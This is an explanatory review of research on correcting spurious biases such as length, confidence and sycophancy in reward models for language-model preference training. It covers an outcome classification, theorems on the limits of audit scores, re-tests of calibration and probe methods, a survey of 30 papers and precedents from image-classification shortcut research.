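Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any untargeted spurious attribute changed.

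| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | Higher | Unchanged |
| Contaminated success | Higher | At least one changed |
| Bias substitution | Unchanged or lower | At least one changed |
| Overcorrection | Lower | Unchanged |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The GRPO run at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for true quality. A correction's class can also change when a developer estimates it on different data. For example, a length correction fitted to human preferences may remove a different amount of reward than one fitted to a language model's preferences.

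These definitions don't distinguish an increase in a spurious attribute from a decrease. Suppose a length correction also makes a policy less sycophantic and leaves quality unchanged. Under the table's definitions, this is bias substitution, although most developers would be pleased with it. The result for BiasReducer's Llama policy was similar, with less sycophancy and almost no change in quality. Papers that use the classification should therefore report whether each attribute increased or decreased.

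### Identical test scores, different outcomes

Researchers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. The paper's first theorem shows that no score computed from such data can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the researchers know the exact quality of every response.

The proof uses a simplified model with three attributes, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, and the correction removes the weight on length. The attributes are uncorrelated in the test data, but four starting policies write responses in which they are correlated in different ways. With β = 1, the correction has these effects:

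| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test data, so the test scores are identical. The outcome depends on the starting policy, and the test contains no information about that policy.

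Confidence falls in the substitution row, so the proof's example of substitution doesn't involve a second bias getting stronger. Changing the correlation between length and confidence to −0.5 fixes this, because confidence then rises by 0.5 and the rest of the argument still holds.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards, and removing a bias can increase that scale. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a correction raises the standard deviation of the rewards from about 1.12 to 1.41. If the developer leaves β unchanged, the policy then trains as if they had also lowered it by a fifth.

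According to the second theorem, researchers can identify the class of outcome if they measure true quality and every spurious attribute on the responses of both optimized policies. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the classes, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. The result covers only the attributes researchers thought to include, and a comparison of averages would miss a policy that became overconfident on half of its answers and underconfident on the other half.

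### The assumptions behind the theorems

The first theorem proves that test scores can fail completely, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with their performance under PPO. These correlations are high enough to make RewardBench accuracy useful to developers, but not high enough to justify relying on it alone.

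The proof also requires test data that differ from what the starting policy writes. If the test set consists of the starting policy's responses and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate the optimized policy's averages without training that policy. This works poorly when optimization favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces. For example, a sample of 1,000 responses will probably include none of a kind that appears once in 10,000, so the weighted estimate will leave that kind out.

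A more basic difficulty is deciding which attributes are spurious. The paper calls an attribute spurious if, for a given prompt, it has no bearing on true quality once the other listed attributes are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition because longer answers can contain more information. The paper handles this by stipulating that any attribute a developer chooses to correct is spurious. If the developer chooses wrongly, quality can drop after training.

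Before the penalty, stated confidence predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.72, so it carries information about correctness, at least when comparing answers to different questions. A policy that became more confident only where it was right would be an improvement. In the GRPO experiment, the falling AUC is therefore better evidence of harm than the rise in average confidence.

### Calibration and probes on responses to the same prompt

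The re-tests of published corrections concern a simpler gap, between how a correction is measured and how the reward model is used. Lamparth and colleagues repeated the best-of-64 comparison of Huang's length calibration and Fein's probe on the same five reward models. As in Fein's results, calibration nearly removed the correlation between reward and length across prompts but not within them. The table gives calibration's results for each model, with correlations measured within prompts.

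| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
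| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

(The win rates are length-controlled and compare the calibrated model's choices with the uncorrected model's.)

After calibration, the four newer models favored shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. This is likely because calibration estimates the effect of length from answers to different prompts. In mathematics, hard problems tend to have long solutions with low scores. Calibration would treat this pattern as a penalty on length and add points to long solutions, including in comparisons between two solutions to the same problem.

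The practical effects were mostly small. AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K, but every other change in accuracy was below one point. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B developed the strongest preference for short responses but still won slightly more than half of its comparisons, so even the within-prompt correlation does not reliably predict quality. The team ran calibration only at its standard strength, which Huang and colleagues intended developers to adjust.

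The probe again did better than calibration on average. But the averages match those in Fein's paper to the last reported digit, and the two papers share several authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

These tests can show that calibration failed for some models, but not whether it overcorrected a bias or replaced it with another, because none of them measured the confidence or sycophancy of the selected responses.

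### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then applied their classification to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, Huang's calibration and Fein's probe, the evidence comes from the re-tests.
- Twelve others trained or selected with the corrected reward and found better quality, but did not report enough about other spurious attributes to rule out substitution.
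- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's quality.

No paper in the survey measured how confident the resulting policy's responses were, even though a length penalty rewards the policy for dropping hedges.

The survey is evidence that corrections are incompletely tested, not that they often replace one bias with another. A correction that worked perfectly would still fail this standard if its developers measured only length and win rate. The standard is also demanding, because testing a finite list of attributes can't rule out a change in an attribute that wasn't tested.

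Park and colleagues (2024) show how a bias can survive outside the test data. They added a length penalty to DPO, which has no separate reward model but implies a reward through the policy's probabilities. With ordinary DPO, that implied reward correlated weakly with length on the preference data and substantially on the policy's own responses. The penalty shortened the responses, but in 11 of 12 penalized settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their implied reward.

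### Correcting several biases at once

If correcting length strengthens confidence, an obvious response is to correct both. In the first simplified model, this leaves weights of (0, 0), and neither attribute moves. But suppose the reward model also overrates invented detail, with a weight of 1, and that invented detail has a correlation of −0.5 with length and none with confidence. The shifts would then be as follows:

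| Biases removed | Length | Confidence | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length and confidence | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who tracked only confidence would see it rise after the first correction and return to its starting level after the second, but would miss that invented detail stayed at twice its original level. The reward model in the GRPO experiment may well have biases of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues note that a separate audit of it by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found ten attributes that the model rewarded but a language-model judge disliked, including hallucinated supporting details, made-up quotations from officials and triple spaces between words.

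For this reason, the paper recommends that developers claim only that they found no substitution among the attributes they measured. It suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy under best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with two starting policies from different model families. It also recommends reporting the spread of rewards before and after the correction, and using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

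The order of corrections can also matter. For linear corrections of a fixed reward, removing length and then confidence gives the same result as removing both together. This no longer holds if the developer combines different methods, such as calibration for length and a probe for hedging, or re-estimates the second correction after the first has changed the reward. In those cases, the recommendation is to report both the sequential and the joint result. Removing two related attributes can also discard useful information they share.

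If quality falls, a developer can repeat the experiment with only part of the correction. An improvement at some intermediate strength means the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the attribute probably contained real information about quality. The GRPO experiment tried only two penalties, both strong enough to make responses shorter than they were originally, and neither improved TriviaQA accuracy.

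### Precedents in image classification

Researchers in image classification had encountered the same problem earlier with shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in the training images but not elsewhere. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

*Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), an early version of a 2022 paper by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, compared methods that receive labels for a bias with methods that don't. On a set of handwritten digits with several planted biases, the researchers labeled one bias at a time and hid the others. Three of the methods that used labels, including one that gives extra weight to underrepresented groups, reduced the labeled bias to some extent but remained vulnerable to the hidden ones.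 Two others did no better on the labeled bias than on the hidden ones. This result is milder than Zhiheng Li's because the methods left the hidden biases in place rather than strengthening them.

A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that the usual tests show only that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it has learned useful features instead. Another, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), calls for research on how coexisting shortcuts affect one another and mentions null-space projection, the technique behind Fein's probe, as a possible starting point.

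The question of when removing one bias strengthens another is still open. *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) observes that training data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them. It adds that the field has lacked a theory of when partial coverage makes the remaining shortcuts worse.

### Whether the argument applies to bias-agnostic methods

Lamparth and colleagues define substitution for corrections that target a named attribute, so the definition doesn't directly fit ensembles, InfoRM and RRM, which have no such target. The evaluation problem applies to these methods more readily, because the proof relies on one set of test scores being compatible with many starting policies, which is true however a developer produced the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limit to hold for methods that change the training data or loss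 of a DPO policy, but they don't prove it separately. The second theorem's measurements can compare any two policies. A bias-agnostic method that does well on RewardBench or RM-Bench therefore still needs a test on an optimized policy.

Such methods can themselves cause substitution if they reduce biases unevenly. In the first simplified model, length and confidence both have a weight of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. Halving both weights also halves both shifts, from 0.5 to 0.25. But a method that does not explicitly target length could still lower the weight on length to 0.2 and the weight on confidence only to 0.9. Confidence would then shift by 0.8, compared with 0.5 without correction.

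The bias-agnostic methods covered earlier probably weaken some biases more than others. Averaging reward models leaves the errors they share, and RRM should weaken a bias toward length more than a bias toward agreeing with a user's false claims. If answers that agree with false claims also tend to be short, as the endorsements in the Reddit data were, RRM could make a policy more sycophantic, though this prediction is untested.

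The effect may also depend on whether a method edits a finished reward or trains a new reward model. A penalty, calibration or probe removes the reward for length and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose a developer instead fits a new linear reward to the same scores by least squares, without using length as an input. If length and confidence have the same correlation of −0.5 in the training responses, the weight on confidence drops from 1 to 0.5, because confident responses tend to be short and the original scores favored long ones. The policy's confidence then shifts by 0.5, as it did before the correction. This result assumes that the training responses resemble the policy's own and that the reward is linear, which real reward models are not, but it is a reason to test retrained and edited reward models separately. The GRPO experiment covers only an edited reward.
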